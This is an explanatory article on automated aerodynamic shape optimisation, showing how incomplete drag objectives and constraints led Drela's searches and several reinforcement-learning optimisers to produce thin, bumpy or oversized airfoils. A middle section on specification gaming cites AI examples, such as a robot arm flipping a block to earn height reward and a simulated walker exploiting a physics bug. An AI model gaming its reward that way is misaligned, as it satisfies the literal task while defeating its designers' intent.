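# How automated aerodynamic design goes wrong when the drag objective is flawed or incomplete

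## How a computer optimises an aerodynamic shape, and where the goal can go wrong

Aerodynamic shape optimisation is an automatic search for shapes that move through air with less resistance, or with a better balance of lift and resistance. Aircraft designers use it for wings, tails and engine housings, and car designers use it for bodywork. The software alters a shape, computes how air would flow around it, scores the result and alters the shape again. It stops when no small change improves the score, or when it has used its allotted computing time.

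*Engineering Design Optimization*, a textbook by Martins and Ning, contrasts this with the older way of working, in which an engineer analyses a design, decides whether it is good enough and changes it by experience. In design optimisation, an algorithm makes the changes, based only on the numerical values of the objective (the quantity to minimise or maximise) and the constraints (the conditions a shape must meet). Engineers use their judgement before the run, when they choose the objective, the constraints and which parts of the shape may change. Anything they forget to include has no influence on the outcome. Martins and Ning think a first formulation is unlikely to give a valid and practical design, and they expect engineers to inspect the result and rewrite the problem.

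### One pass of the loop

The search starts from an existing shape and a list of design variables, the adjustable numbers that define it. One common scheme, free-form deformation, puts the shape inside a box of control points. Moving a point moves the nearby surface, and the points' displacements are the design variables. An airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) requires tens of design variables and a whole wing requires hundreds, according to *Machine Learning in Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, a review of the field by Li, Du and Martins (2022).

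Their worked example is MACH-Aero, an open-source optimisation program. At each pass, its optimiser produces a new set of design variables. A geometry routine deforms the surface to match and evaluates constraints such as thickness. Another routine deforms the mesh, the grid of small cells that fills the air around the shape. A computational fluid dynamics (CFD) solver then calculates the flow numerically, cell by cell, and uses it to calculate the lift and drag, which is the step that takes the most computing. A companion solver computes how those forces would respond to a small change in each variable. The optimiser uses these results to choose a direction and a step length, which set the variables for the next pass.

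### Lift, drag and the drag coefficient

Lift is the part of the air's force at right angles to the motion, and drag is the part that opposes the motion. NASA's *What is Drag?* describes several sources of drag. Friction drag comes from air rubbing along the surface, and depends on the air's viscosity and on the boundary layer, the thin sheet of slowed air next to the skin. Pressure drag, or form drag, comes from uneven pressure around the body. In an ideal fluid without friction, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains, the pressure on the rear of an airfoil would exactly cancel the pressure on the front. In real air the pressures don't fully cancel, which leaves a net backward force. A wing also creates induced drag when it produces lift, and near the speed of sound shock waves add wave drag.

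To compare shapes, engineers divide out speed, air density and size. NASA's *Drag Coefficient* gives the definition:

Cd = D / (q × A), where q = ½ρV²

Here D is the drag force, ρ the density of the air, V the speed, q the dynamic pressure and A a reference area. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) in air of density 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, the dynamic pressure is ½ × 1.2 × 30² = 540 pascals. If the car has a frontal area of 2 square metres and a drag force of 270 newtons, Cd = 270 / (540 × 2) = 0.25. Using an area of 4 square metres would give 0.125 for the same car and force, so a drag coefficient means little without its reference area. This is usually the frontal area for cars and the wing area for wings, where the symbol is CD.

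The drag coefficient also depends on the flow conditions. NASA warns against measuring it at low speed and applying it at twice the speed of sound, because wave drag appears in between. A drag score therefore applies to a particular operating point, meaning one combination of speed, lift and other conditions.

The lift coefficient, CL, is the lift force divided in the same way by dynamic pressure and area. NASA gives the induced part of a wing's drag coefficient as CL² / (π × AR × e), where AR is the aspect ratio (the slenderness of the wing) and e is an efficiency factor. Halving the lift therefore cuts this part of the drag to a quarter. A search with no condition on lift could reduce drag by producing a wing with too little lift for the aircraft to fly, so designers usually fix CL.

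### The problem in symbols

Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *ShapeBench*, a collection of test problems for comparing optimisers, write the task in its standard form:

minimise J(u, x) over x in X

subject to R(u; x) = 0, gᵢ(u, x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(u, x) = 0

The list of design variables is x, and X is the set of values they may take. The flow state u is, in a typical CFD solver, the pressure, velocity and density in every cell of the mesh. R is the residual, the amount by which u fails to satisfy the equations of fluid motion around the shape defined by x, so R = 0 means the solver has reached a consistent flow. J is the objective, a single number such as CD. Each g is a condition with a limit. If the main beam inside a wing needs 12 centimetres of depth and t centimetres are available, then g = 12 − t, which must not exceed zero. Each h is a condition with an exact target, such as h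 = CL − 0.5 for a wing that must fly at a lift coefficient of 0.5.

In this statement, J and the constraints stand in for everything the designer wants, and R stands in for the behaviour of real air. The search has access only to these substitutes.

A small example in Martins and Ning shows how literal the result can be. If the goal is the lightest structure and there is no lower bound on the thickness of its parts, the mathematical answer has parts of negative thickness, because these have negative weight. Engineers are unlikely to think of forbidding this until it happens, but the bound still has to go into X.

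### How the search picks the next shape

Gradient methods compute the slope of J with respect to every design variable, then adjust the variables in the direction that lowers J. Evolutionary methods keep a population of shapes, discard those that score poorly and vary the good ones to produce new candidates. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose the most promising shape to evaluate next. The newest methods give a large language model earlier designs and their scores, and the model writes new values for the variables or a small program that generates them.

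Gradient methods owe their position in aerodynamics to the adjoint method, a way of getting all the slopes at once. Giles (2001), in *Adjoint Methods for Aeronautical Design*, explains it with a little linear algebra. The slope for variable number k is

dJ/dxₖ = (∂J/∂u)(du/dxₖ) + ∂J/∂xₖ

and the awkward term is du/dxₖ, the response of the whole flow to that one variable. It solves the linear system (∂R/∂u)(du/dxₖ) = −∂R/∂xₖ, which has a different right-hand side for every k, so 300 variables call for 300 large solutions. The adjoint route solves a single transposed system,

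(∂R/∂u)ᵀ v = (∂J/∂u)ᵀ

after which dJ/dxₖ = −vᵀ(∂R/∂xₖ) + ∂J/∂xₖ. The vector v does not depend on k, so the same v serves three variables or 300. It does depend on J. A constraint on another quantity computed from the flow, such as the wing's tendency to pitch nose-down, needs an adjoint solution of its own. Freedom to change the shape is therefore nearly free, while each aerodynamic constraint adds to the bill, and that is an unfortunate pair of prices for anyone worried about forgotten constraints.

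Specialists disagree about which search method is best. Li and colleagues favour gradient-based methods for problems with many variables, because the number of evaluations that gradient-free methods need tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of variables. Plaban, Bachman and Renganathan (2025), in *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions*, compared both kinds on two airfoils and a wing and judged the gradient-free ones competitive. They used fewer than 50 variables, so their result doesn't settle which kind is better for problems with hundreds. The choice matters less for the failures described here, because all of these methods optimise the score, and a better method reaches the best score sooner whether or not the resulting shape is useful.

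### Where machine learning enters

Learned models can be used for three tasks in the loop, most commonly to predict drag. A surrogate is a fast model, now often a neural network, trained on simulation results to estimate drag without solving the flow. Designers use surrogates to save computing time. Fazliani and colleagues list about 90 processor-hours for one CFD simulation of a passenger car and 0.02 for the surrogate. At those rates, a search of 3,000 evaluations would take 270,000 processor-hours by simulation and 60 by surrogate.

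A learned model can also generate the shapes. Li and colleagues note that a design space with many variables contains large regions of abnormal shapes, such as airfoils with wavy surfaces, for which a CFD solver may never converge on a solution. Training a generator on real airfoils narrows the space. Plaban and colleagues describe one such system, by Chen and colleagues, in which a generative adversarial network (a pair of neural networks, one producing shapes and the other distinguishing them from real ones) turns a short list of numbers into an airfoil. A Bayesian optimiser then searches over those numbers.

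The third job is proposing designs. Language models are used for this, as is reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward.

Many of the classic failures occurred with standard methods. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) used a conventional flow solver and a textbook gradient search, and still obtained airfoils with odd little bumps fitted to the conditions he had tested. He blamed the formulation of the problem, because he thought the technique had given the correct answer to the problem as posed.

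That diagnosis also applies to learned systems. Replacing the flow solver with a surrogate changes how the software computes J, but J is still the same objective. A surrogate that reproduced Drela's solver perfectly would have led the same search to the same bumps. Real surrogates also add their own errors, and because they are fast, a search can try far more shapes, including those where the errors are largest.

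### A wrong goal and a wrong measurement

Researchers in artificial intelligence call the general pattern specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without putting the block on the blue one.

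An airfoil optimiser has no intentions, so the word "gaming", which suggests cheating, fits only as a description of the outcome.

Krakovna and colleagues warn that when a specification is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may miss the strange solution and land near the intended one by default, while a strong algorithm will find the strange one. Drela had seen the same problem in wing sections two decades earlier. Faster computers and gradients that took little computation had let him use many more design variables, and the surprises grew as he added them. The problem therefore has to be specified more carefully as the search improves.

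DeepMind's term covers badly chosen rewards, learned reward models that generalise poorly, and simulator bugs, such as one that let a simulated walking robot hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues group these problems because each involves a false assumption in the task description. For aerodynamic design, it is more useful to separate them because they need different fixes.

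When the goal is wrong, the optimiser can compute the drag correctly and still produce a shape nobody wants. For example, an optimiser with no constraint on cabin height might flatten a car into a slab. A wind tunnel would confirm the low drag, but nobody could sit in the car. When the measurement is wrong, the shape scores well because the simulation or surrogate underestimated its drag, and a wind tunnel would reveal the error.

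Others have made this split before. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, separates "misspecified fitness functions", where experimenters asked for something other than what they intended, from "unintended debugging", where evolution exposed software faults that nobody knew about. Martins and Ning also distinguish the two when they warn that an optimiser tends to exploit weaknesses in one's "formulation or model".

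A more accurate flow solver corrects a wrong drag measurement but not a wrong goal. The optimiser would still produce the slab-shaped car, only with its drag computed more precisely. Adding a constraint can correct a wrong goal, but if the measurement is wrong, the constraint only keeps the optimiser out of the region where someone has already noticed the error. One design can have both faults, as the slab-shaped car would if the software had also underestimated its drag.

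The optimisation loop can go wrong in five places. The objective and constraints may leave out something the designer needs, such as room for a structure or a surface that a workshop can make. There may be too few operating points, so that a shape does well at the tested conditions and badly between them. The flow simulation may give the wrong drag because its equations simplify the air's behaviour or its mesh is too coarse for the shape. A learned drag predictor may give the wrong drag for shapes that are out of distribution, meaning unlike its training examples. Finally, a learned shape generator may drift towards shapes that no longer correspond to a real vehicle. Such shapes are useless to a manufacturer, and the predictor's drag values for them may be wrong because they are out of distribution.

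## What the drag objective and its constraints leave out

In 1987 Mark Drela, an aerodynamicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed the DAE-11 airfoil for *Daedalus*, an aircraft powered by one person pedalling. He used older methods, specifying the pressures he wanted along the surface and altering the outline directly. A decade later he gave the same airfoil to his gradient search, which used no machine learning, to see whether software could lower its drag.

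### A wing section with no room for a spar

Drela minimized the drag coefficient (CD) with a fixed lift coefficient as the only constraint. The design variables were the heights of 40 sine waves laid along the surface, ranging from one long wave between nose and tail to fine ripples. The search eventually produced a very thin airfoil that nobody could build. The first sign of trouble was a re-entrant trailing edge, where the outline at the rear cut back into the body instead of closing to an edge.

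Drela thought this kind of result "entirely expected". Thinning the section lowered the computed drag, and his formulation gave no value to the space inside, which has to hold the spars, the long beams that carry the wing's bending load. He therefore added constraints, and after several attempts settled on a lift coefficient of 1.25 and the five conditions below. Lengths are percentages of the chord, the straight distance from the airfoil's front edge to its rear edge.

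| Condition | Value | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness at 33% of the chord | 12.8% of the chord | The main spar doesn't fit |
| Thickness at 90% of the chord | 1.4% of the chord | The rear spar doesn't fit |
| Trailing-edge angle | 6.25° | The rear edge becomes too thin to make, or re-entrant |
| Leading-edge angle | 180° | The nose sharpens into a chisel |
| Pitching-moment coefficient, CM | −0.133 | The air twists the wing nose-down more strongly, and the structure has to be heavier |

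The 180° leading-edge condition means that the upper and lower surfaces meet at the nose with the same slope, as they do on any rounded front.

The pitching moment is the least obvious omission. Drela found that the search made CM much more negative, which at the same lift means that the lift acts further back along the chord. This didn't increase the calculated drag, but it made the wing heavier, and the program didn't compute weight. On a human-powered aircraft, the pilot has to pedal to keep that weight in the air. Drela could recognise the problem because he knew the aircraft.

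He required all of these to exactly equal their values for the original airfoil. Each of the five conditions in the table removes one degree of freedom, so a problem with K wave heights has K − 5 left to optimise. The search covers only shapes that satisfy every condition.

Even these five conditions were incomplete. With them, the search produced airfoils that did well only near the lift coefficients Drela had tested. When he tested more lift coefficients, the result still had a strongly curved trailing edge, a hollow in the upper surface at about 70% of the chord and changes of curvature underneath, all of which would have been hard to make with the building methods of human-powered aircraft. Drela saw no way he could have predicted these features, and thought he would probably have to reformulate the problem with new constraints and solve it again.

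*NeuralFoil* (2025) repeats the exercise with a neural-network surrogate of the same name, trained on 7.5 million runs of XFoil, an older analysis program also by Drela. The paper uses Drela's formulation as a test, with minor changes such as turning most of the equalities into limits, and solves it in about seven seconds on a laptop. The optimised airfoil is close to the DAE-11 in shape and performance, but its underside has a slight hollow about 15% of the way back, where Drela's hand-drawn section is flatter.

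The hollow matters because the wing's skin, a thin plastic film (Mylar) that the builders shrank over the ribs, would lift off the rib there and form a bubble. Optimising with XFoil itself gave the same hollow, so the neural network's errors can't be the cause. Neither optimisation accounted for the film in its objective or constraints.

### A jet airfoil with the right thickness in one place

Drela's second trial used the RAE-2822, a well-known airfoil for flight just below the speed of sound. He fixed the lift coefficient, the two edge angles and the thickness at 35% of the chord, which he held at 12.06% of the chord length. Minimising drag at Mach 0.74 under these constraints reduced it by 40%.

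The airfoil was still unsuitable for a jet transport. A jet transport's wing carries the bending load in a wide box of spars and skins, which needs depth across its whole width. The search had kept the depth at the one specified place but considerably reduced the box's average depth.

To repair this, Drela replaced the thickness condition with one on strain, the amount by which the skin stretches or shortens when the wing bends. For a given bending load, the strain at a point on the skin is

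ε = (y − y₀) / ∮(y − y₀)² t ds

where y is the height of the point, y₀ the height of the section's bending centre and t the thickness of the skin. The integral in the denominator runs around the outline and measures the section's stiffness in bending. For a simple box with flat skins a distance h apart, the formula reduces to a strain proportional to 1/h, so a box half as deep stretches its skin twice as much. Drela averaged the squared strain over the box, took the square root and held the result at a fixed value. This amounts roughly to a condition on the box's average depth.

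The box regained its depth, and drag was still 37% below the starting value at the tested speed. Comparing the two runs shows that thinning the box had reduced drag by only about three percentage points. A designer would have immediately refused to give up the depth for so little, but the search thinned the box because the formulation gave its depth no value except at one point.

The repaired airfoil had a new fault, a severe hollow in its underside ahead of the box and a smaller one behind it. Drela had placed the box between 15% and 65% of the chord and set the skin thickness in the strain formula to zero outside it, so the airfoil's shape there had no effect on the structural condition. The front hollow helped aerodynamically by adding lift on the lower surface. Drela thought it might not be feasible in practice, and noted again that the problem had not been apparent at the outset.

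The constraints for the RAE-2822 also omitted the pitching moment, although the DAE-11 trial had shown that it could drift. In a later run over four speeds, the moment became more negative.

### Which drag number to minimise

Constraints aside, the objective itself can be the wrong number. Suppose that car A has a drag coefficient of 0.30 and a frontal area of 2.2 square metres, while car B has 0.28 and 2.5 square metres. (The figures are invented.) Drag force is q × Cd × A, so at a given speed the product Cd × A decides which car has less drag:

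A: 0.30 × 2.2 = 0.66 square metres

B: 0.28 × 2.5 = 0.70 square metres

Car B has a lower drag coefficient than car A but 6% more drag. At 108 km/h, where the dynamic pressure is 540 pascals, the drag is about 356 newtons on A and 378 on B. Software that minimises Cd and recalculates the frontal area for every candidate will choose B. It can lower Cd by making a car bigger, provided that the frontal area grows by a larger percentage than the drag.

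The opposite error comes from dividing every candidate's drag by the same reference area. If car A is shrunk by 10% in every direction, its frontal area falls to 81% of the original, and so does its drag force, if we ignore the small effect of size on the flow pattern. Dividing by the old area of 2.2 square metres then gives a coefficient of 0.243 instead of 0.30. The score improves by 19%, although the car's proportions are the same and the passengers have 27% less space.

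A fixed reference area makes the drag coefficient proportional to the drag force, which is usually what the designer cares about. This is harmless if the size of the shape is also fixed. If the shape can shrink, however, the smallest permitted object will usually have the least drag.

In *Numerical investigation of minimum drag profiles in laminar flow*, Chen, Cakal and colleagues (2020) searched for the two-dimensional shape with the least drag in slow, smooth flow, using neural networks to predict the flow. The search started from a circle and minimized the drag force itself. They held the cross-section area constant; otherwise, the search could have reduced the force by shrinking the circle.

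They used the drag coefficient only to check their flow calculations on the circular cylinder, and they calculated it by dividing the drag by the projected length, the height that a shape presents to the flow. Using this coefficient as the objective could have ranked the shapes differently. Suppose a slimmer shape encloses the same area as the circle but has 20% less drag and 40% less height. Its coefficient would be 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, times the circle's, so a search that minimized the coefficient would reject the shape despite its lower drag.

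The lift-to-drag ratio, a common objective for airfoils, looks safer because the reference area cancels out. It also rules out shapes with low drag but no lift. However, it does not specify how much lift the wing should produce. Take a wing whose drag coefficient is 0.02 + 0.04 × CL², where the first term covers friction and pressure drag and the second is induced drag. An aircraft that cruises at CL = 0.45 has a total drag coefficient of 0.0281 and a lift-to-drag ratio of 16.0. The ratio peaks at 17.7 when CL = 0.71. A search that maximises the ratio would move to that lift coefficient, and an aircraft with the same weight and wing area would have to fly about 20% slower for lift to equal weight.

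That might suit a glider, but not an airline that has to keep to a schedule. When weight and speed are fixed, the designer already knows the lift, so minimising drag at that lift gives the best lift-to-drag ratio.

### Penalties in place of limits

Some optimisation programs can treat a condition such as CL = 0.45 as a strict requirement. Others add a penalty to the objective that worsens the score of any shape that misses the target. Programmers like penalties because they work with any search method. However, the search will accept a shape that misses the target whenever the reduction in drag outweighs the penalty.

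A short calculation shows how this happens. Let K·CL² be the induced drag, with K standing for the 1/(π × AR × e) in NASA's formula. Let CL* be the lift coefficient that the aircraft needs, and let λ be the weight of the penalty. The search has to

minimise K·CL² + λ(CL* − CL)²

At the minimum the slope with respect to CL is zero:

2K·CL − 2λ(CL* − CL) = 0

Solving for CL gives λ·CL*/(K + λ), which leaves a lift shortfall of

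CL* − CL = K·CL*/(K + λ)

With K = 0.04 and CL* = 0.45, a weight of 10 gives a shortfall of 0.0018, which hardly matters. A weight of 1 gives 0.017, or 4% of the lift, and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.129, or 29%. The wing of a ten-tonne aircraft would then support only about seven tonnes at the intended speed.

Someone who looked only at drag wouldn't notice the problem. With λ = 0.1, the induced drag is 49% lower than at the required lift, entirely because the design produces too little lift.

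The lift shortfall never quite reaches zero, however large λ is, because the squared penalty is almost flat close to the target. A small loss of lift there adds almost no penalty but reduces drag immediately. Raising λ reduces the shortfall, but a very large λ can make the problem harder to solve numerically, because changes in the penalty then far outweigh the differences in drag that the optimizer has to detect.

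The right weight also depends on the units. Aerodynamicists often express drag in counts, where one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001. If someone switches the drag term to counts and leaves λ at 10, K effectively becomes 400. The lift shortfall is then 400 × 0.45/410 = 0.44, which is nearly all of the lift.

A penalty proportional to the size of the miss, μ|CL* − CL|, puts the best score exactly at the target if μ is large enough. Specifically, μ must exceed the slope of the drag at the required lift, which in this example is 2K·CL* = 0.036. With a smaller μ, the search settles at CL = μ/(2K), which is 0.25 for μ = 0.02. In a real problem, nobody knows the slope at the solution before solving it. The penalty also has a sharp corner at the target, which gradient methods handle badly.

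Drela's program avoided the guess by using Lagrange multipliers. A multiplier is also a weight on the constraint, but the program solved for it together with the shape, using the constraint as an additional equation. Here the multiplier would be 0.036, and there would be no shortfall.

### Learned optimisers that needed repair

Penalties are especially common in reinforcement learning because the program learns from one number, the reward. The programmer can restrict the shapes the program can draw, but any other requirement has to be part of the reward.

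In *Direct shape optimization through deep reinforcement learning* (2019), Viquerat, Rabault and colleagues trained a neural network to draw two-dimensional shapes by placing up to four points, which the software joined with smooth curves. A flow simulation calculated each shape's lift and drag, and the reward was the lift-to-drag ratio. With all four points free to move, the best airfoil grew to fill the whole region in which the network could place them. It would presumably have grown further in a larger region.

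In another experiment, with three movable points, Viquerat and colleagues wanted the shape to keep the area of the starting cylinder (π, or about 3.142), so they subtracted the relative error in area from the reward. This penalty changed the best shape's area from 2.733, which was 13% too small, to 3.176, about 1% too large, and lowered the lift-to-drag ratio by roughly 30%. They called such constraints "weakly enforced".

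In their training records, the networks with and without the penalty produced similar areas for the first 2,000 or so shapes. The penalised network began to correct the area only after its reward had levelled off, and the change barely showed in the reward curve. Someone who stopped training when the curve went flat could have ended up with shapes of the wrong area. This was a single training run, so the timing may not be typical.

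A more recent system gives a clearer measurement of what a missing requirement does. Ramos, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer learning-enhanced deep reinforcement learning for aerodynamic airfoil optimisation*, trained a program to modify airfoils in up to 100 small steps, using 18 numbers to describe the shape and XFoil to calculate the forces. They first rewarded increases in the lift-to-drag ratio alone. Then, to protect the structure, they multiplied the ratio by

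λ = exp(−σ(x − 1)²)

where x is the current maximum thickness divided by the initial one, and σ sets the strength of the penalty. (This λ is a multiplier between 0 and 1, unlike the weight in the lift example.) An airfoil that keeps its thickness has λ = 1 and loses nothing. At σ = 15, a 12% change in thickness gives λ = 0.81, so the program still profits from the change if it raises the lift-to-drag ratio by more than 24%.

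Ramos and colleagues trained a separate program for each of several values of σ and tested each program on more than 1,800 airfoils. The gains in the table are in units of lift-to-drag ratio.

| σ | Average gain | Average change in maximum thickness | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 140 | 64% | 81,920 |
| 2 | 108 | 22% | 120,832 |
| 15 | 91 | 12% | 120,832 |
| 30 | 94 | 8% | 501,760 |
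| 100 | 84 | 5% | 1,001,470 |
| 1,000 | 54 | 7% | 501,760 |

With no penalty, the program changed the maximum thickness by almost two-thirds on average. Even a weak penalty removed most of that change. At σ = 15, about a third of the original gain had disappeared, which suggests roughly how much of it depended on ignoring the structure. For the NACA0012, a common starting airfoil, the ratio rose from 38 to 249 without the penalty and to 104 with it.

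Raising the weight from σ = 100 to 1,000 (last row) preserved thickness no better and cut the average gain by about a third. At 1,000, a 7% change in thickness multiplies the ratio by less than 0.01, so most of the program's experiments would have received almost no reward, which may have made learning difficult. Ramos and colleagues call their main choice of σ = 15 arbitrary and leave the decision to the user, who has to know how much preserving thickness matters.

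Ramos and colleagues also ran particle swarm optimisation, an older method in which a group of candidate shapes moves through the design space together. Its software accepts a target thickness as a geometric constraint. Particle swarm optimisation changed the maximum thickness by an average of 0.67%, against 11.5% for the learned program at σ = 15. The researchers report better aerodynamic results for the learned program, but some of its advantage may have come from its greater freedom to change the thickness.

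For each run, Ramos and colleagues recorded the thickness of the airfoil with the best lift-to-drag ratio, without applying the penalty when they selected it. This favours shapes that are thinner but perform better, so the figures may overstate how far the learned program strayed when judged by its own reward.

Maximum thickness is an incomplete description of a structure, and Ramos and colleagues call it a proxy. The thickest point can move along the chord, and the rest of the section can get thinner, without changing the maximum. Drela's trial with the RAE-2822 went wrong in a similar way.

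### Freedom as a selling point

Some researchers see geometric restrictions as a handicap. In *A reinforcement learning approach to airfoil shape optimization*, Dussauge, Sung and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier learned optimisers for having too little freedom to explore, and gave as an example the limits that Viquerat and colleagues placed on their points. The program built by Dussauge's team could change the thickness and camber (the curvature of the section's midline) at chosen positions along the chord. In different runs, the team rewarded it for a higher lift-to-drag ratio, more lift or less drag.

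They argue for giving the program freedom because limits based on existing airfoils may exclude better ones that nobody has thought of. They also report that many of the resulting shapes resembled published airfoils, which they take as evidence that the program had learned sensible behaviour.

The main safeguard was the flow solver, XFoil. If it failed to reach a solution for a shape, the program received a large negative reward, which Dussauge and colleagues treated as a check against abnormal geometry. This check is weak because, as *NeuralFoil* notes, XFoil can analyse a physically impossible airfoil whose upper and lower surfaces cross. XFoil also does not test whether a spar fits, and a very thin section with smooth flow around it may be easier to solve than a practical one.

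The choice of variables also limited which shapes the program could explore, serving some of the purpose of explicit constraints but less visibly. In an early version, the program could move individual points, and it could tangle the outline by pulling a point on the upper surface below the lower one. Changing the variables to thickness and camber produced more realistic airfoils.

Wang and Hu (2024), in *A mechanism-driven reinforcement learning framework for shape optimization of airfoils*, minimise drag with the flow equations as the only constraint. As written, their problem does not require the airfoil to produce lift or have any thickness. Their software smooths the outline as it changes, mainly to keep the mesh usable. This rules out some bad shapes but does not ensure room for anything inside the wing.

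These papers study search methods, and a simple objective makes the methods easier to compare. But the practice is widespread. Ramos and colleagues write that most studies of airfoil optimisation consider only aerodynamic efficiency. Anyone who applies such a method to a real wing has to add the missing requirements.

### Standard constraints and their limits

An engineer might reasonably reply that each failure shows which constraint was missing, and that once engineers add it, the next run satisfies it. Design software now comes with examples that include the usual constraints.

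*Single Point Optimization*, a tutorial from MDO Lab, the group behind the MACH-Aero program, minimises the drag of a NACA0012 airfoil by adjusting ten shape variables. It requires a lift coefficient of 0.5, an internal volume at least as large as the original and a thickness of at least 10% of the original. It also requires the upper and lower control points at each end of the airfoil to move by equal and opposite amounts, so that the shape variables can't tilt the whole section. Tilting it would have the same effect as changing the angle of attack, the wing's angle to the oncoming air, which is already a separate variable.

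MDO Lab's *Optimization Tutorial* for a related program, CMPLXFOIL, uses slightly different constraints. The volume and nose radius must each be at least 85% of the original, and the thickness at least 25%. The stated purpose is to produce practical airfoils and keep the search away from impossible ones, such as those whose surfaces cross.

Either list would have prevented the collapse of the DAE-11, mainly through the volume condition. The NACA0012's maximum thickness is 12% of its chord, so a floor of 10% of the original thickness would by itself let the thickest part shrink to 1.2% of the chord. The volume condition stops the section from becoming thin everywhere, but the search can still move thickness from one place to another.

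Neither tutorial constrains the pitching moment, specifies where a spar must fit or forbids a hollow underside. These are teaching examples, and a team designing an airliner would add many more constraints, but it would still have to choose which ones and set their values. The two tutorials come from the same group, yet they require an airfoil to keep different amounts of volume and thickness, and the flow equations can't be used to determine which amounts are right.

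General rules against strange shapes can also help. *NeuralFoil* recommends requiring positive thickness everywhere and limiting "wiggliness", the squared second derivative of each surface summed along the chord. The second derivative is large where the slope changes quickly, so wiggliness is high for surfaces with ripples or sharp bends. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests a limit of four times the starting airfoil's wiggliness.

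A limit on ripples excludes some shapes that might have been better, and Drela warned that restricting the search could produce a significantly inferior design. He also found it unclear how much restriction any given problem needed. The odd shapes return if the rule is too loose, but if it is too tight, the search can do little more than make small improvements to the original.

Drela answered the reply about constraints by saying that the right objective and constraints "are not knowable at the outset" without extensive experience of closely related problems. In both of his trials, he began with a formulation that seemed plausible and discovered what it left out by looking at the result. He concluded that airfoil design by optimisation was still cut and try, but that the engineer now revised the problem statement instead of the shape.

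A company designing its tenth airliner wing has a long list of conditions from the previous nine, and most of them will carry over. Such a list is least reliable for a new type of vehicle or an unfamiliar way of building one, which is also where a designer might most hope for an unexpected shape. Drela considered optimisation useful for problems with unusual structural demands, as long as someone could state those demands precisely.

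If a fast surrogate cuts a run to seven seconds, an engineer can examine a result, add a condition and run the search again many times in an afternoon. *NeuralFoil* presents this rapid feedback as one of the tool's benefits. But the engineer still has to recognise what is wrong. The airfoil with the hollow underside met every condition in its formulation, and spotting the fault required someone who knew that the builders would stretch plastic film over the ribs.

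## Shapes tuned to the few flight conditions that were tested

An aircraft rarely stays at one flight condition for long. It needs less lift as it burns fuel and gets lighter, and the pilot changes speed and height to suit the weather and air traffic control. A search that computes drag at a single operating point doesn't account for these changes. Even with the five geometric and pitching-moment constraints, Drela's search produced a modified DAE-11 that was better than the original only over a narrow range of lift.

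Hicks and Vanderplaats had already encountered this problem in 1977. When they minimised an airfoil's drag at Mach 0.75 (three-quarters of the speed of sound), its drag at Mach 0.70 increased, according to Padula and Li's *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*. Drela's experiments are more informative because he traced the loss in performance to particular features of the surface.

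### A bump that works at one lift coefficient

In his first constrained run, Drela minimised the drag coefficient at a lift coefficient of 1.25. He repeated the run with 5, 10, 20 and 40 design variables. As he added variables, the drag fell and then levelled off, which suggested that the 40-variable airfoil was the optimum for the problem he had set, or at least a local optimum.

He then calculated the drag of each airfoil over a wide range of lift coefficients. The more variables the search had, the narrower the range in which its airfoil had less drag than the original. The airfoils designed with many variables had the best scores but were the least useful, because their graphs of drag against lift had a sharp point at the tested value and the range of benefit was almost zero.

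The size of the drag reduction at the tested point is unclear. Drela gives it as 13%, from a CD of 0.0994 to 0.0836, but those two numbers imply 16%. They are also about ten times too large for the paper's graph, whose axis runs from 0.0080 to 0.0100. A misplaced decimal point would explain the mismatch with the graph but not the difference between 13% and 16%.

The search obtained its gain by raising a bump on the surface. To see why this helped, we have to follow the boundary layer:

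1. Over the front of the airfoil the layer is laminar, meaning that it flows smoothly, with little mixing.
2. Further back the pressure rises, which slows the layer until it leaves the surface. It continues as a free shear layer, a sheet of moving air above a pocket of nearly still air.
3. The shear layer becomes turbulent. It starts to mix with the still air underneath, and the mixing brings it back down to the surface. The closed pocket is called a separation bubble, and the mixing that closes it adds drag.
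4. A bump in the right place just reaches the shear layer at the point where it turns turbulent. The layer reattaches there with much less mixing, so the drag falls.

The bump is fixed in place, but the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift, the shear layer is still laminar when it reaches the bump, where it separates and forms a bigger bubble than the airfoil would have had without the bump. At higher lift, the change to turbulence moves rapidly forward, ahead of the bump. The turbulent layer then covers more of the surface, causes more friction and thickens quickly, and the airfoil soon stalls (loses lift because the flow has separated).

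### Two bumps, then six

*Daedalus* needed its airfoil to work at lift coefficients from about 1.0 to 1.5, so Drela next used both ends of the range:

J = ⅓ CD(at CL = 1.0) + ⅔ CD(at CL = 1.5)

This is multi-point optimisation, which minimises a weighted sum over several operating points. Drela chose the weights by trial, because the upper end mattered more and equal weights would have compromised it. The resulting airfoil had two bumps, one at each bubble position. Its drag was low at the two tested values and noticeably higher away from them. He still judged it worse in practice than his original airfoil, though better than the one-point airfoil.

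His third objective used six lift coefficients:

J = [5 CD(0.8) + 6 CD(1.0) + 7 CD(1.2) + 8 CD(1.4) + 9 CD(1.5) + 10 CD(1.6)] / 45

The numbers in brackets are lift coefficients, which extend slightly beyond the expected range to give some margin at the ends. With 90 design variables, the search produced an airfoil with six bumps. At a lift coefficient halfway between two tested values, the shear layer came down in the valley between two bumps, where only the usual mixing could close the bubble. The drag curve therefore had a small dip at each tested value.

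The scallops were much shallower than before, and the six-point airfoil seemed slightly better than the DAE-11 over the lower part of the lift range. Drela thought denser sampling would probably remove the bumps. Apart from the bumps, his three airfoils were converging on one shape, so the search was finding features that suited the design problem in general as well as features that suited only the tested points.

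### Shock waves move too

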